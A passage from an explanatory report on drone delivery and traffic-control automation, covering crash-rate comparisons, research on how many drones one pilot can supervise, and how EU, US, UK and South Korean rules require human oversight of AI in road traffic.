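| Pendleton, December 2024 | Nothing in the four seconds of each fall | No fallback caught the false altitude | A normal shutdown started wrongly |
| Orlando, December 2024 | Check the files and settings before launch | The geofence was too close to the audience | Could not give the intended protection |
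| Tolleson, October 2025 | Stop the second launch | The first drone's data show no avoiding manoeuvre | Apparently failed to start |

In the first three cases, software stopped the motors while the drone was high in the air. The M2 was designed to do this in response to a wide range of faults, including one that left the drone able to fly. A more gradual response, such as slowing down and descending before cutting power, would have given the flight director time to act. It would also have kept the drone over the city for longer, which could be worse if the fault was about to disable it completely.

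In both Pendleton and Tolleson, two drones failed in the same way within minutes of each other. A second drone is a poor backup for the first if it runs the same software or relies on the same morning scan. Companies that fly many identical drones therefore need a quick way to ground or reroute all of them after one loss, before anyone understands the cause.

### Why accident rates can't be compared

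Calculating a crash rate requires counts of both crashes and flights. Accident investigators establish what happened to the drones that crashed, but they do not count the flights that ended safely. Figures for those flights come mostly from the operators, who report them in different units.

| Operator | Published activity | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Swiss Post and Matternet | About 3,000 successful flights by January 2019 | Leaves out the flights between the two crashes |
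| Amazon | "Hundreds of thousands" of packages in 2026, nearly 6,000 a day | Too vague to calculate a rate |
| Wing and Zipline | More than 2 million deliveries worldwide by November 2025 | Combines two companies with different drones |
| Sky Elements | About 300 shows in three years for the Orlando pilot | Counts one pilot's shows, not drone flights |

The Swiss figure is one crash in about 3,000 flights up to January 2019, according to UAS Vision's *Swiss Post Suspends Drone Delivery Service After Second Crash*. Because it is based on only one crash, the true rate could plausibly have been anywhere from one in 500 to one in 120,000 flights.

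An accident rate depends on what is counted. If each of the Orlando pilot's 300 shows had used 500 drones, he would have supervised 150,000 drone flights. One accident would then be a rate of one in 300 shows, about one in 3,500 flights if all 43 lost drones are counted, or one in 150,000 flights if only the drone that injured someone is counted.

Amazon's rate of building strikes in 2026 is uncertain because its delivery total is given only as "hundreds of thousands." SlashGear's *Direct Delivery* (2026) reports that an MK30 hit an apartment building in Richardson, Texas, in February. Together with the Michigan garage crash, that makes one building strike per 150,000 deliveries if the total is 300,000, or one per 450,000 if it is 900,000. Neither rate includes crashes that did not make the news.

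Official records are also incomplete. The NTSB classed the Waco cable strike as a "non-action event" and did not investigate, although Amazon had reported it. AeroXplorer's *Amazon Prime Air MK30 Drone Strikes Richardson Texas Apartment Building* says the NTSB had not opened a formal investigation into the Richardson crash either. Mint reports that the NTSB was still deciding whether to investigate the Michigan crash, while Aviation Week's *Amazon Crash Focuses Attention On Drone Delivery Expansion Plans* says it was already investigating. An emergency landing that damages nothing may leave no public record, yet records of such landings would show how often the drones get into trouble.

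The categories are also inconsistent. In the copied records, Pendleton counts as an accident and Tolleson as an incident, though the drones were substantially damaged in both and the NTSB lists no injuries in either. A count of accidents alone would include the Pendleton crash at a closed test range but leave out the two Tolleson collisions with a crane on a working building site. The injury count for Tolleson is also uncertain, since The Washington Times (2025) quotes police as saying that one person needed treatment for smoke inhalation.

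Test crashes need to be counted separately from delivery crashes, because a company that tests harder may crash more often at its test range and less often over houses. Amazon says its trials are meant to push its drones to their limits, and two of its MK30s collided in September 2024 during a test of how they cope with a failed engine. To compare operators fairly, a regulator would need each of them to report flights, hours, crashes and unplanned landings under the same definitions, separately for tests and deliveries. It would also have to check a sample of those reports against the flight logs.

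## Can one person supervise many automated decisions at once?

The flight director in Zurich was watching only one drone and couldn't save it. Delivery companies want a single pilot to supervise dozens, and a traffic management centre may already cover hundreds of junctions. Whether one person can supervise them all depends less on how many there are than on how many need help at the same time and how long they can safely wait.

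### Why watching a reliable machine is hard

The psychologist Bainbridge (1983) gave the classic account of this problem in *Ironies of Automation*, writing about chemical plants and aircraft cockpits. She pointed out that designers automate the tasks they know how to specify and leave the operator to do the rest and watch the machine. The more advanced the control system, the more may depend on that person when something goes wrong.

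Bainbridge cites experiments from around 1950 on vigilance, the ability to keep paying attention when little happens. Even highly motivated people could not watch an uneventful display effectively for more than about half an hour, and a control room shift lasts much longer. Having operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because they can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Alarms work better, but then someone has to notice when the alarm system itself has failed.

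Automation bias is the tendency to rely on what a machine reports or recommends instead of checking. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had people monitor a simulated flight, some with a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to alert them to events, those people missed more of them than people without it did. Some also followed its wrong advice although their other instruments were correct. The Orlando crew, who launched on green indicators, ran a similar risk.

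Operators also lose skills they don't use. Bainbridge writes that an experienced operator who has only monitored for a long time may control the process like a beginner, overcorrecting and then struggling to tell whether the machine or the correction is at fault. Yet people usually have to take over when the process is already behaving strangely, which takes more skill than usual. She worried that early automated plants were relying on skills their operators had gained by running them by hand, and that the next operators would not have those skills. An engineer who never retimes a junction by hand may gradually forget how its queues behave, though a drone pilot who can only pause or land the aircraft has little manual skill to lose.

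The person taking over also needs time to understand the situation. Bainbridge describes manual operators who arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. In an emergency, someone who has only been monitoring has to decide with far less information.

Even a rested, skilled and attentive person can't check every decision a computer makes. Bainbridge calls this an "impossible task", because the designers installed the computer to decide faster and with more information than a person could. The operator can judge only whether the results look acceptable. On I-24, where the software sets about 134 speed limits a minute, staff can notice a limit that makes no sense for the traffic, but they can't verify the calculation behind each limit.

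### How many drones fit into ten minutes

A simple formula estimates how many vehicles one person can control. Olsen and Wood developed it for ground robots in *Fan-out*, and drone researchers later adopted it. It uses neglect time, which is how long a vehicle can work acceptably without attention, and interaction time, which is how long a person needs to deal with a vehicle when it needs attention.

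Number of vehicles = neglect time / interaction time + 1

Suppose a drone can fly for 10 minutes by itself and then needs 30 seconds of a pilot's time. The formula gives 600/30 + 1, or 21 drones. While one drone flies alone, the pilot has just enough time to attend to the 20 others.

At that number, the pilot is busy every second. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites several studies in which performance fell sharply once people were busy more than 70 per cent of the time. In the example, that threshold would limit the pilot to 14 drones.

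The formula also assumes that drones need help one at a time, that the pilot responds immediately and that the pilot always attends to the right one. *An Analysis of Heterogeneity in Futuristic Unmanned Vehicle Systems* (Nehme and Cummings, 2007) rejects all three assumptions as unrealistic. Bad weather, for example, can make several drones need help at once. If a squall affects eight of the 21 drones, the last one waits three and a half minutes while the pilot deals with the other seven. If it affects all 21, the last one waits ten minutes.

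Cummings and Mitchell therefore added waiting time to the formula:

Number of vehicles = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

Waiting time is the time a drone spends in the queue while the pilot helps others, plus the time before the pilot notices that it needs help. If a drone typically queues for 30 seconds and goes unnoticed for another 60, the estimate falls from 21 drones to 600/(30 + 90) + 1, or 6.

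Cummings and Mitchell present the corrected number as an upper limit, not a prediction of what a particular pilot can manage. It is also based on averages, so a company could stay within it on an ordinary day and still leave a drone waiting for minutes in a squall.

### Four drones in one simulator, 76 in another

Cummings and Mitchell tested the correction by asking 12 people to supervise four simulated drones. Most had military or flying experience, but none had operated a drone professionally, and they received 90 to 120 minutes of training. Each completed two half-hour sessions, one with seven events that required a change of plan and one with 13. The mission was military, but much of the work was rerouting the drones around hazards and keeping them on schedule.

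The participants worked with one of four levels of computer support, three people to each:

- a table of times and tasks
- the same information as a coloured timeline
- the timeline, with warnings of busy periods and suggestions for avoiding them
- the timeline, with software that carried out some actions by itself unless the person vetoed them within 30 seconds

Problems that nobody had noticed caused 63 per cent of all waiting time in the easier session and 72 per cent in the harder one. When the researchers entered the measured waits for the harder session into their formula, the estimated number of drones per person fell by 36 to 67 per cent, depending on the level of support. The smallest fall came with the software that acted by itself, which shortened the work but did not stop people from overlooking things.

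People who received the suggestions became absorbed in perfecting the schedule and lost track of the drones. In the harder session, their drones also queued significantly longer than those of the group whose software acted on its own. Each group had three people, so the results are a reason for caution about advice systems but not a reliable measure of the harm they do.

Other studies found problems even when one person supervised only a few drones. In *Effectiveness of Human-Autonomy Teams in UAV Operations*, a study of people operating the ScanEagle, a small fixed-wing drone, five of six operators violated airspace limits when they managed more than one aircraft. Some overlooked or misdiagnosed errors, and operators reported tunnel vision when two problems occurred together. Aerospace America quotes Virginia Stouffer, a consultant who attended a presentation of tests at NASA's Langley centre,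 as saying that the researchers considered more than four aircraft problematic. Politowicz, who spoke for the researchers, warned that the results might not apply to every kind of drone operation, because the limit depends on what the operator has to do.

*OSU-Wing PIC Phase I Evaluation* (Adams, Sanchez and colleagues, 2024) tested much larger fleets in collaboration with the delivery company Wing, using its simulator and pilots. Six pilots each supervised simulated deliveries around Dallas in two one-hour trials on the same day. The first trial averaged about 27 to 31 drones in the air, and the second had 76.

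In each hour, one crewed aircraft came close enough to need monitoring but no other action, two did so in a later period, and finally the weather turned bad. The right response to the weather was to pause new departures. The researchers estimated workload from heart rate, breathing, eye movements, voice and muscle activity, on a scale where 60 or more meant overload. No pilot's estimated overall workload ever reached 60.

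The result differed from the researchers' own model. They had assumed that a pilot scans a map of many drones efficiently, so that workload grows more slowly than the number of drones, *n*:

Workload = workload for one drone × (1 + 0.5 × ln *n*)

In this part of the model, 76 drones cause only about 17 per cent more work than 30. The full model, which includes the extra work from unexpected events, still predicted overload, with averages of 78 for the smaller fleet and 92 for the larger. Eye tracking suggests that the real pilots had an easier time because they were supervising an area of sky and left most of the work on each drone to its software. They looked most at the display of crewed aircraft and less at the one showing Wing's drones.

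The bad weather was a better test of whether the pilots would notice a rare event. About 52 minutes into each trial, an experimenter changed the text of a coded weather report on the screen. The pilots knew roughly when to expect an update. In the first trial, more than two minutes after the change, four of the six failed a question that checked whether they had reacted. Three failed a second question three and a half minutes later. The timing fits the half-hour limit on vigilance, but the researchers did not vary when the report changed, so an earlier change might have gone unnoticed too.

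The pilots did better in the second trial, when they supervised more than twice as many drones. Adams and colleagues think this was because the pilots had learned to expect the weather. Since every pilot supervised the larger fleet second, the study can't separate the effect of more drones from the effect of practice.

Adams and colleagues also report that pilots answered 93 to 96 per cent of the awareness questions correctly. These scores are less impressive than they look, because a pilot who answered "no" to all 12 yes-or-no questions in a trial would have got ten right without looking at the screen. The correct answer was usually "no" because nothing was supposed to change until the weather did.

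The study shows that trained pilots can monitor about 76 highly automated drones for an hour without measurable overload if their main decision is whether to pause departures. The researchers also conclude that they have debunked the theory that more drones make a pilot's performance worse, but six pilots are too few to support that, especially as the trials always ran in the same order. The pilots had no command to land individual drones, so the study provides little evidence of how they would handle eight emergencies in a squall.

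Workload may depend more on other factors than on the number of drones. In the first trial, half of the pilots supervised ten bases and the other half supervised 24, with similar numbers of drones in the air. While two crewed aircraft were nearby, pilots with 24 bases looked up information or adjusted their displays an average of 51 times in ten minutes, compared with 24 times for those with ten bases. DroneLife (2026) reports that a working group on a NASA contract found that communication demands affect workload most. Samantha Emerson, who leads the work, also lists the density of other air traffic and the size of the area as factors.

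Giolando, Bhagat Smith and Burgess modelled one pilot supervising a large delivery fleet and also found that the number of drones had only a small effect on workload. Two of them had also worked on the Wing study, so this is not independent confirmation. In Military & Aerospace Electronics' *NASA awards Aptima contract to help define safe human-to-UAV ratios*, Emerson says there is currently no systematic way to set a safe ratio.

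### From four drones per pilot to a hundred

American regulators have still had to decide how many drones one person may supervise. The FAA does this case by case, usually by waiving the rule that one pilot may fly only one small drone at a time.

| Operation | Drones per pilot | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Police forces with Skydio X10 drones | 4 | Not published with the announcement |
| Sunflower Labs security drones | 6 | The company announced the ratio |
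| Manna delivery drones | 10 | The line-of-sight rule still applies; flight between 130 and 210 feet; parachute; average wind no higher than 7 metres per second |
| Wing, under its 2025 waiver | 100 | Visual observers, geofence and separate flight termination; no paid deliveries beyond visual line of sight |

The police approvals cover forces in New York, San Francisco, Oklahoma City and Omaha, according to DroneXL (2026). The figure of six comes from Design & Development Today's *Startup Granted FAA Waiver*, which carries the company's announcement.

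One Wing pilot may supervise 100 drones, but only with help from visual observers. The FAA's *Certificate of Waiver* (2025) for the company requires enough observers to watch the airspace for at least two miles around each drone in flight. The waiver also bars Wing from carrying other people's property for payment beyond visual line of sight. Wing's paid deliveries run under a separate exemption and an air carrier certificate, according to the FAA's *Finding of No Significant Impact and Record of Decision* (2026) on its Houston operations, so the figure of 100 can't be taken as the approved ratio for those deliveries.

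The FAA's *Certificate of Waiver* (2025) for Manna sets a lower number but controls the conditions more tightly. Its wind limit keeps drones on the ground in weather that might make many of them need help at once. Both waivers also require that a fault in one drone not interfere with the others, but this doesn't cover a shared cause such as a sudden storm, which can put several working drones in trouble at the same time.

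These numbers don't show that a pilot at Wing can safely handle 25 times as many drones as a police officer. A police pilot may have to follow a moving suspect or search a roof, while a delivery drone flies a planned route. The pilot in Orlando supervised 500 drones that were all meant to stay inside one closed area. A ratio of drones to pilots therefore means little unless the regulator also publishes what the pilot has to do and who else is watching.

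### Alerts and overrides in traffic control rooms

Operators in a traffic management centre divide their attention among alerts much as drone operators divide theirs among drones. England's smart motorways give a rough idea of the load. In the 2025 test of the stopped-vehicle radar, one stretch of the M1 produced 428 alerts in 24 hours, or one every 3.4 minutes. If an operator needs a minute to check each one on CCTV, that stretch takes up 30 per cent of the operator's time. Three such stretches would take up 89 per cent, well above the level at which performance suffers, and alerts are likely to bunch at busy times.

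False alerts add to this load and may slow people's responses. If operators kept finding an empty road, they would have good reason to respond less quickly to the next alert, including when a car really had stopped.

England's radar targets and Tennessee's planned count of changed or ignored recommendations are poor measures of how well operators respond. A road agency would need to know how many alerts each operator handles per hour, how many real ones they miss, and whether their overrides were right. Without those figures, an agency can use the drone studies to understand the general problem, but not to decide how many people to put on a shift.

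An agency could test operators in a simulator by giving them a known number of false alerts and bad timing plans and recording which ones they catch. Doing the same on a live system would be a mistake. Bainbridge warns against artificially increasing the rate of computer failures to keep operators alert, because they will stop trusting the computer.

### Can a human overseer make a bad system easier to accept?

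Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, argues that requiring human oversight can do harm. His paper *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) surveys 41 policies that call for such oversight and draws on evidence that people are generally unable to do what these policies expect of them. If so, the requirement leaves the algorithm's flaws in place while making it look safe enough to use. It also lets agencies and suppliers avoid responsibility for the harm, since a person was supposed to catch the error.

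Green would instead require the agency to justify using an algorithm at all, and to provide evidence that the proposed oversight works, before adopting the algorithm. The public would then have a say through a democratic review.

His concern applies to traffic control even though a green light affects people less than, say, a court decision does. Suppose a council tells residents that operators remain in control of its new adaptive signals. If those operators can change priorities but can't stop an unsafe green in time, the statement is true but misleading. Residents may then accept the system without realizing that their real protection is the conflict monitor, and without asking whether the timings give slow walkers enough time to cross.

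One reply is that oversight fails mainly when designers give people the wrong job. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) argues that human variability is indispensable, although engineers often treat it as a liability to remove or control. San Francisco's power cut supports this view, because crews directed traffic by hand when no signal controller could have. People can also do well when they have only a few decisions to make, know what to look for and have time to act.

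The Wing study supports both sides. The pilots passed every awareness question about a single crewed aircraft, which was on the display they watched most. In the same hour, most of them were slow to react to a line of changed text. They had time for both, but the changed text was harder to notice than the aircraft.

Green has the stronger argument when a company or agency presents a person's presence as the safeguard but can't show that the person catches errors. His objection is much weaker when realistic tests have shown that a person can do the task, which is close to what he asks for himself. A supervisor could reasonably have been expected to stop the second launch at Tolleson, but not to save the drone in Zurich.

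### Matching the remedy to the delay

Designers can make supervision more realistic in several ways. The table shows how five of them would apply to the squall, where eight drones each need 30 seconds of attention.

| Remedy | Effect on the eight drones | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm priority | The drone with the least battery gets help first, but the last still waits three and a half minutes | A wrong ranking hides an urgent case |
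| Automatic safe default | A drone that gets no answer in time lands or holds by itself | The default may be dangerous in that place |
| Staffing limit | A second pilot cuts the longest wait to 90 seconds | Pilots with little to do may stop paying attention |
| Practised failures | If practice cuts each response to 20 seconds, the last drone waits 140 seconds | Nobody can rehearse an unknown fault |
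| Authority to shut down | Pausing departures stops more drones from joining the queue | It does nothing for drones already in trouble |

The time available to respond to a failure should determine which remedy comes first. Bainbridge recommends automatic shutdown where it is simple and cheap, as it is at a junction where the signals can flash red. For failures that develop within seconds, she wants a reliable automatic response whatever it costs. If that is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she advises against building the system. People can take over if they have several minutes to work out what is happening and the process can safely be left alone in the meantime.

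An alarm has to direct the pilot to the cause. Wing's waiver requires its control station to alert the pilot to degraded performance, a lost link, an intruding aircraft or a drone leaving its permitted area. If a squall triggers three alerts for each of eight drones, the pilot gets 24 messages about the same squall. Software that groups these alerts would save more time than louder warnings. Bainbridge expected too many warnings to confuse people. *HAT m:N Cognitive Task Analysis (CTA)* describes an interface that NASA's Ames centre has built for operators responsible for 100 small drones, which combines a map with a list of events and alerts.

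A system should also make its failures obvious. Bainbridge notes that automatic control can hide a fault by compensating for it until it no longer can. An adaptive junction might do this by giving longer and longer green lights to a road with a blocked lane. The operator sees working lights and moderate queues until the traffic backs up into the next junction. An alert for unusually long green phases would give earlier warning than one for long queues.

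Regulators could base a staffing limit on waiting time instead of a fixed number of drones. They would ask the company how many drones a plausible shared failure could affect, how long each would take to sort out and how long the last one could safely wait. If the last drone in the squall example can wait two minutes, one pilot is too few and two are enough. The second pilot has to be available immediately, and the two need a quick way to divide the drones. NASA researchers are studying such teams, and *Operator Workload and Task Allocation in m:N Operational Architectures* describes an experiment in which ten drone specialists chose how to allocate delivery tasks. Adding staff has limits, because the Wing pilots already rated their workload as too low.

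Bainbridge points out that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators so rarely experience failures. She recommends teaching general strategies, since trainers can't simulate faults that nobody has thought of. Training is also harder for drone pilots because the waivers for Wing and Manna allow training flights only under the ordinary rules, which limit a pilot to one drone. Pilots therefore have to rehearse the failure of a whole fleet in a simulator, or they will first face it during deliveries.

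The authority to shut down operations works best with a written rule for when to use it. Both waivers require operations to stop as soon as is safe if people are in danger or the pilot loses contact with an observer. If one drone stops communicating for no known reason, a pilot who has to weigh that against lost deliveries may wait for more information. A rule suspending launches whenever a drone disappears, which Tolleson lacked, would spare the pilot that decision.

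## Which laws require human oversight of AI in road traffic control?

Few laws explicitly require human oversight of AI in road traffic control. The European Union's AI Act will require it for some traffic systems from 2 December 2027, and South Korea has had a comparable requirement since January 2026. In the United States and the United Kingdom, road authorities and their engineers are responsible for signals and signs under rules that mostly predate the use of machine learning in traffic control. Where the law leaves a gap, a city can set its own requirements in its contract with the supplier.

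### When traffic software counts as high-risk in the EU

Point 2 of Annex III to the EU's AI Act classes AI as high-risk if it is meant to be a safety component in the management and operation of road traffic. The law firm Jones Day's briefing *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026) lists the main duties for high-risk systems: risk management, data governance, transparency, human oversight and registration in an EU database.

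The EU rewrote the definition of a safety component in July 2026, in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. A component now qualifies in either of two ways:

- its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property
- its failure or malfunction endangers the health and safety of people or property

AI used only for non-safety aspects of performance optimisation, service efficiency, automation or convenience does not qualify, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. Suppliers of adaptive signals mostly advertise shorter waits, so many cases will depend on whether a failure would be dangerous.

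The software also has to count as AI. A controller that only follows rules written by engineers probably doesn't, but software can count without being a neural network. The amended act has a code for AI based on search and optimisation, which might fit a scheduler such as Pittsburgh's Surtrac.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) came out in May, two months before the definition changed, so they use the older one. They require the AI to directly protect the physical integrity of the infrastructure. The table applies the new definition to three kinds of system, using the draft's examples as a guide.

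| System | Is its purpose safety? | Could its failure endanger people? | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Congestion optimiser that only analyses traffic | No | Only if someone acts on bad advice | Not high-risk |
| Congestion optimiser that changes the lights | Usually not | Yes, in some situations | Probably high-risk, but open to dispute |
| Pedestrian detector that extends the crossing time | Yes | Yes, if the basic time is too short for slow walkers | High-risk |
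| Speed-limit controller that warns of queues | Yes | Yes, if drivers reach a queue without warning | High-risk |

The congestion optimiser is the hardest to classify. The Commission counts software that monitors traffic and adjusts the lights as high-risk, but not analytics that trigger no change. In a related example about a controller that gives some road users priority, it argues that the AI prevents collisions between crossing streams of traffic. At most junctions, however, the permitted phase list and the conflict monitor prevent those collisions.

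Under the draft, readers should also consider whether a backup system could prevent the harm. A supplier could therefore argue that its optimiser isn't high-risk because there is a conflict monitor. This is a good argument about conflicting green signals, but not about a queue that the software leaves standing across a railway line, which the monitor can't detect. The Commission's other, stronger reason for including the priority controller is that a malfunction could cause gridlock and block ambulances.

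The pedestrian detector best fits the act's description of a safety component. According to ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 55 Classification of high-risk AI systems in critical infrastructure*, these components directly protect infrastructure or people, but the system can function without them. A crossing still works if its camera fails, but the failure can be dangerous, depending on how engineers set the basic crossing time. If that time is long enough for slow walkers and the camera only adds to it, a pedestrian the camera misses is no worse off than at an ordinary crossing. But if the city has shortened the basic time, expecting the camera to extend it, that pedestrian may still be in the road when traffic starts.

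A supplier might try to avoid the high-risk label by describing the detector as a way to spare drivers unnecessary waiting, since the supplier determines the intended purpose through its instructions and advertising. The failure test limits this tactic, because a detector that pedestrians rely on is dangerous when it fails, however the supplier describes it.

Read literally, Recital 55 would exclude software that controls a whole junction, because the junction can't work without it. That would exempt the AI with the most control. A recital helps courts interpret a law but can't override its articles, so the failure test should prevail.

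A European version of Tennessee's speed-limit software would meet both tests. It is meant to warn drivers of queues, and a missing warning can lead to a rear-end crash. The draft gives no speed-limit example, but the Commission lists chain-reaction crashes in congestion among the dangers its priority controller prevents.

The draft's other examples are inconsistent. It classifies a translation tool for control room staff as high-risk, although the tool does not control signals. It does not classify predictive maintenance software as high-risk, even though it elsewhere treats detecting worn parts as a safety function if neglecting them could directly cause harm.

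### The same controller in two towns

The Commission also reads point 2 as covering only AI used by an operator that a member state has identified as a critical entity under a 2022 directive on the resilience of essential services. The same controller could therefore be high-risk in one town but not in another with equally dangerous junctions, if only the first town's operator has been identified as critical.

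A court might not accept this limit. Point 2 refers to "critical digital infrastructure" but to "road traffic" without the word "critical", which suggests that traffic systems need no extra condition. The heading of point 2 supports the Commission, because it is "Critical infrastructure", a term the act defines by reference to the directive. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI general principles* (2026) acknowledge that they are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the act with authority.

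The condition also makes it harder for outsiders to check whether the high-risk rules apply. An operator does not have to tell its supplier that it is a critical entity, so residents may be unable to find out whether those rules protect them at their local crossing.

According to the Commission, a supplier can't make a system low-risk simply by requiring human involvement, but that involvement can help show that the software does only preparatory work, which the act can exempt. There is a good case for exempting an assistant like Miovision's Mateo, which suggests a remedy for an engineer to review, and a much weaker one for exempting a controller that changes the lights while an operator watches.

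The consultation on the draft closed on 23 June 2026, and Jones Day expected a final version before the high-risk duties begin. In September the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page still referred to the draft. The final version must reflect the new definition, and it could usefully explain how a conflict monitor affects the result.

### What Article 14 asks of the person in charge

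Article 14 requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The amended text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, lists what suppliers must enable these people to do. The road traffic examples in the table are interpretations, not part of the law.

| What the person must be able to do | Example in a traffic control room |
|---|---|
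| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for faults | Know that the cameras miss more vehicles in heavy rain, and see when their counts become implausible |
| Remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output | Check a quiet screen against the cameras from time to time |
| Interpret its output correctly | Tell whether a limit of 40 came from the network or from a fixed rule |
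| Decide not to use it, or override or reverse its output | Put a junction back on its stored timetable |
| Intervene, or stop it so that it comes to a halt in a safe state | Hand all the signs to simpler software with one command |

The article does not require a person to approve each action. Oversight measures must match the system's risk, autonomy and context, so an operator may monitor thousands of decisions an hour and intervene when needed. Approving each action would be unworkable with software as fast as Tennessee's.

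At an adaptive junction, the best way to meet the stop requirement is usually to return the signals to fixed times rather than switch them to flashing red. On a motorway, instead of blanking every sign, it would be safer to keep the lower speed limits up until an operator has checked the road or older software has taken over. Someone also has to notice the fault before any stop procedure can be used.

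Making operators aware of overreliance is a weak remedy, because a warning in the manual doesn't overcome the limits on vigilance that Bainbridge described. Article 14 also sets no maximum number of junctions per operator and no response time. A regulator could give the word "effectively" more force by asking for evidence that oversight works, such as simulator test results.

Article 26 requires the road authority itself to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26 Obligations of Deployers of High-Risk AI Systems*. A city that left its control room to one part-time employee, as Kansas City did, would struggle to meet that standard.

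The authority must also monitor the system, report risks and incidents, and keep logs for at least six months, according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page. Six months is short for a fault that nobody notices. England's camera errors went back nearly five years when National Highways cut off the data, so six months of logs would have covered about a tenth of that time. Those cameras did not use AI and were not subject to EU law, but a similar error in a machine-learning system could go unnoticed for as long.

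### The missing rights and the long wait

Road traffic systems remain exempt from two other protections in the amended act. Public bodies must assess how most Annex III systems affect fundamental rights before first using them. The European Commission's *Article 27* page shows that this duty excludes systems under point 2 of the annex, which includes road traffic, and the Omnibus changed only later paragraphs of the article. The Commission's *Article 86* page confirms that, in the text in force since 27 July 2026, point 2 systems are also exempt from the right to an explanation of individual decisions.

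The second exemption matters less for signals, because a red light is rarely a decision about one person. The first, from the rights assessment, is harder to defend. Software that counts vehicles instead of people can make bus passengers and pedestrians wait longer every day, and the assessment would have required the city to identify the groups affected. A city can still do this voluntarily before it chooses what the software should optimise.

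The high-risk duties for Annex III systems begin on 2 December 2027. The act covers systems already in use by then only if their design changes significantly afterwards. But suppliers and users of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design hasn't changed. A city that installs a learned controller in 2026 could therefore run it for more than three years before the Article 14 requirements apply.

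Frequent updates could bring the 2030 compliance date forward. If a European supplier retrained its network after December 2027, the city would need to know whether the retraining was a significant change of design. An authority that treated every retraining as a minor update could postpone compliance until 2030, even if the new network behaved quite differently.

Until the duties begin, the act requires little of a road authority that uses such a system. It bans certain uses of AI, none of them closely related to traffic signals. Suppliers and users must also take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, but the European Union made clear in the Omnibus that they need not guarantee any particular level. Ordinary road and product safety law still applies. Once the duties begin, national authorities will enforce them for traffic systems, even if the supplier also built the general-purpose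 model behind the software.

### Engineers and agencies in the United States

In the United States, the main national rules for traffic signals and signs are in the federal Manual on Uniform Traffic Control Devices (MUTCD). It has no chapter on overseeing AI, but it makes public agencies responsible for traffic control devices and relies on engineers to judge how to use them at a particular place.

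The 2009 edition recommended that agencies keep a record of all timing changes and let only authorised people make them. Adaptive software changes green times every cycle, so an agency can sensibly apply this recommendation only to the software's limits and goals. The edition also prohibited varying the yellow time from cycle to cycle within a timing plan, so the engineer still chose the yellow time even when software controlled the green times.

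State licensing laws generally put a professional engineer in charge of engineering work that affects public safety, so a person is clearly responsible for approving a timing plan. This works less well for a neural network, because the engineer can't check its calculations line by line. Approval of a learned controller should therefore cover the test results, the safety guards and the exact software version.

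Federal rules on AI are closer to Article 14 but apply to few roads. In April 2025 the White House budget office issued memorandum M-25-21 on how federal agencies use AI. It presumes that AI is high-impact when it performs safety-critical functions of critical infrastructure. Agencies must test high-impact AI before use, assess its effects, monitor it, train its operators and provide suitable human oversight, unless they obtain a waiver.

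The memorandum binds federal agencies in their own use of AI. It could apply to signals on a road that a federal agency runs, but not to a state's motorway or a city's junctions, where nearly all American traffic control takes place. Tennessee's project set its own procedure of month-long trials and acceptance tests. Another state could use the memorandum as a model, but would have to adopt its requirements by law, policy or contract.

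Montana's Right to Compute Act of 2025 applies beyond the federal government. It requires organisations that use AI to control a critical infrastructure facility to develop a risk management policy that takes account of a recognised framework, such as the one from NIST, the US standards institute. Ordinary traffic signals probably do not count as such a facility. Even if they did, a written policy would help only if it gave someone the authority and the means to override the system.

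### The United Kingdom and South Korea

The United Kingdom has no general AI statute. Since 2023, the government has instead asked existing regulators to apply broad principles such as safety, transparency and accountability. Road authorities remain responsible for their signals under ordinary traffic law. Regulations prescribe the form of the lights and signs, and the Traffic Management Act 2004 requires local authorities to keep traffic, including pedestrians, moving.

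England formally checks enforcement cameras through type approval, which the Home Office withdrew from the faulty ones. This approval covers the evidence a camera produces, not whether the software chose a sensible speed limit, so a learned speed-limit controller could make poor choices on a road where every camera is approved.

South Korea, where cities use AI cameras to measure traffic at junctions, has the more direct rule. Its AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026 and covers high-impact AI, including AI in the main operation of transport facilities and traffic systems, if it may seriously affect people's lives, safety or basic rights. Businesses that provide such AI must ensure that people manage and supervise it, and must also manage risks and keep records. The government has said it will not impose fines for at least a year. As in the EU, whether the rule covers a signal optimiser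 depends largely on whether officials treat it as a danger to safety or only as a way to reduce delay.

### What a city can put in the contract

A city doesn't have to wait for a law to cover its system. The Commission notes that critical entities can require compliance with the AI Act in their procurement documents without revealing their status, and that other organisations may choose to buy systems that meet the high-risk requirements too. A small town, an American city or a British council could use the same approach. Four conditions address failures that have already happened:

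- **Logs.** The supplier records what the software requested, what a safety guard changed and what the lamps or signs actually showed. The city can read these records without the supplier's help and keeps them for several years. Staff can then look for mismatches like the one behind England's camera errors.
- **Override.** Control room staff can return one junction or the whole network to stored timings, and a technician can do so at the cabinet if the data link has failed. The contract sets a maximum time for each and requires regular practice.
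- **Fallback tests.** Before paying, the city disconnects cameras, data links and power in turn and watches what the junction does. Near a railway it also times the train sequence in the worst case, to avoid another Fox River Grove.
- **Change approval.** The supplier can't retrain the network or alter its limits without written approval from a named engineer. Each new version first runs on live data without controlling anything, as in Tennessee, and the city can restore the previous version.

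The change condition also has to cover small software updates, because one such update preceded the false altitude readings that brought down two Amazon drones in Oregon. Urgent security fixes need a faster process, with a review afterwards, or the city may leave a known weakness unfixed while it waits for approval.

Contract terms can give an agency grounds to end a contract, as the type-approval condition in National Highways' camera contract did, but that condition did not help anyone find the fault. Someone at the city has to read the logs and run the tests, and an agency without those skills may need to pay an independent engineer.

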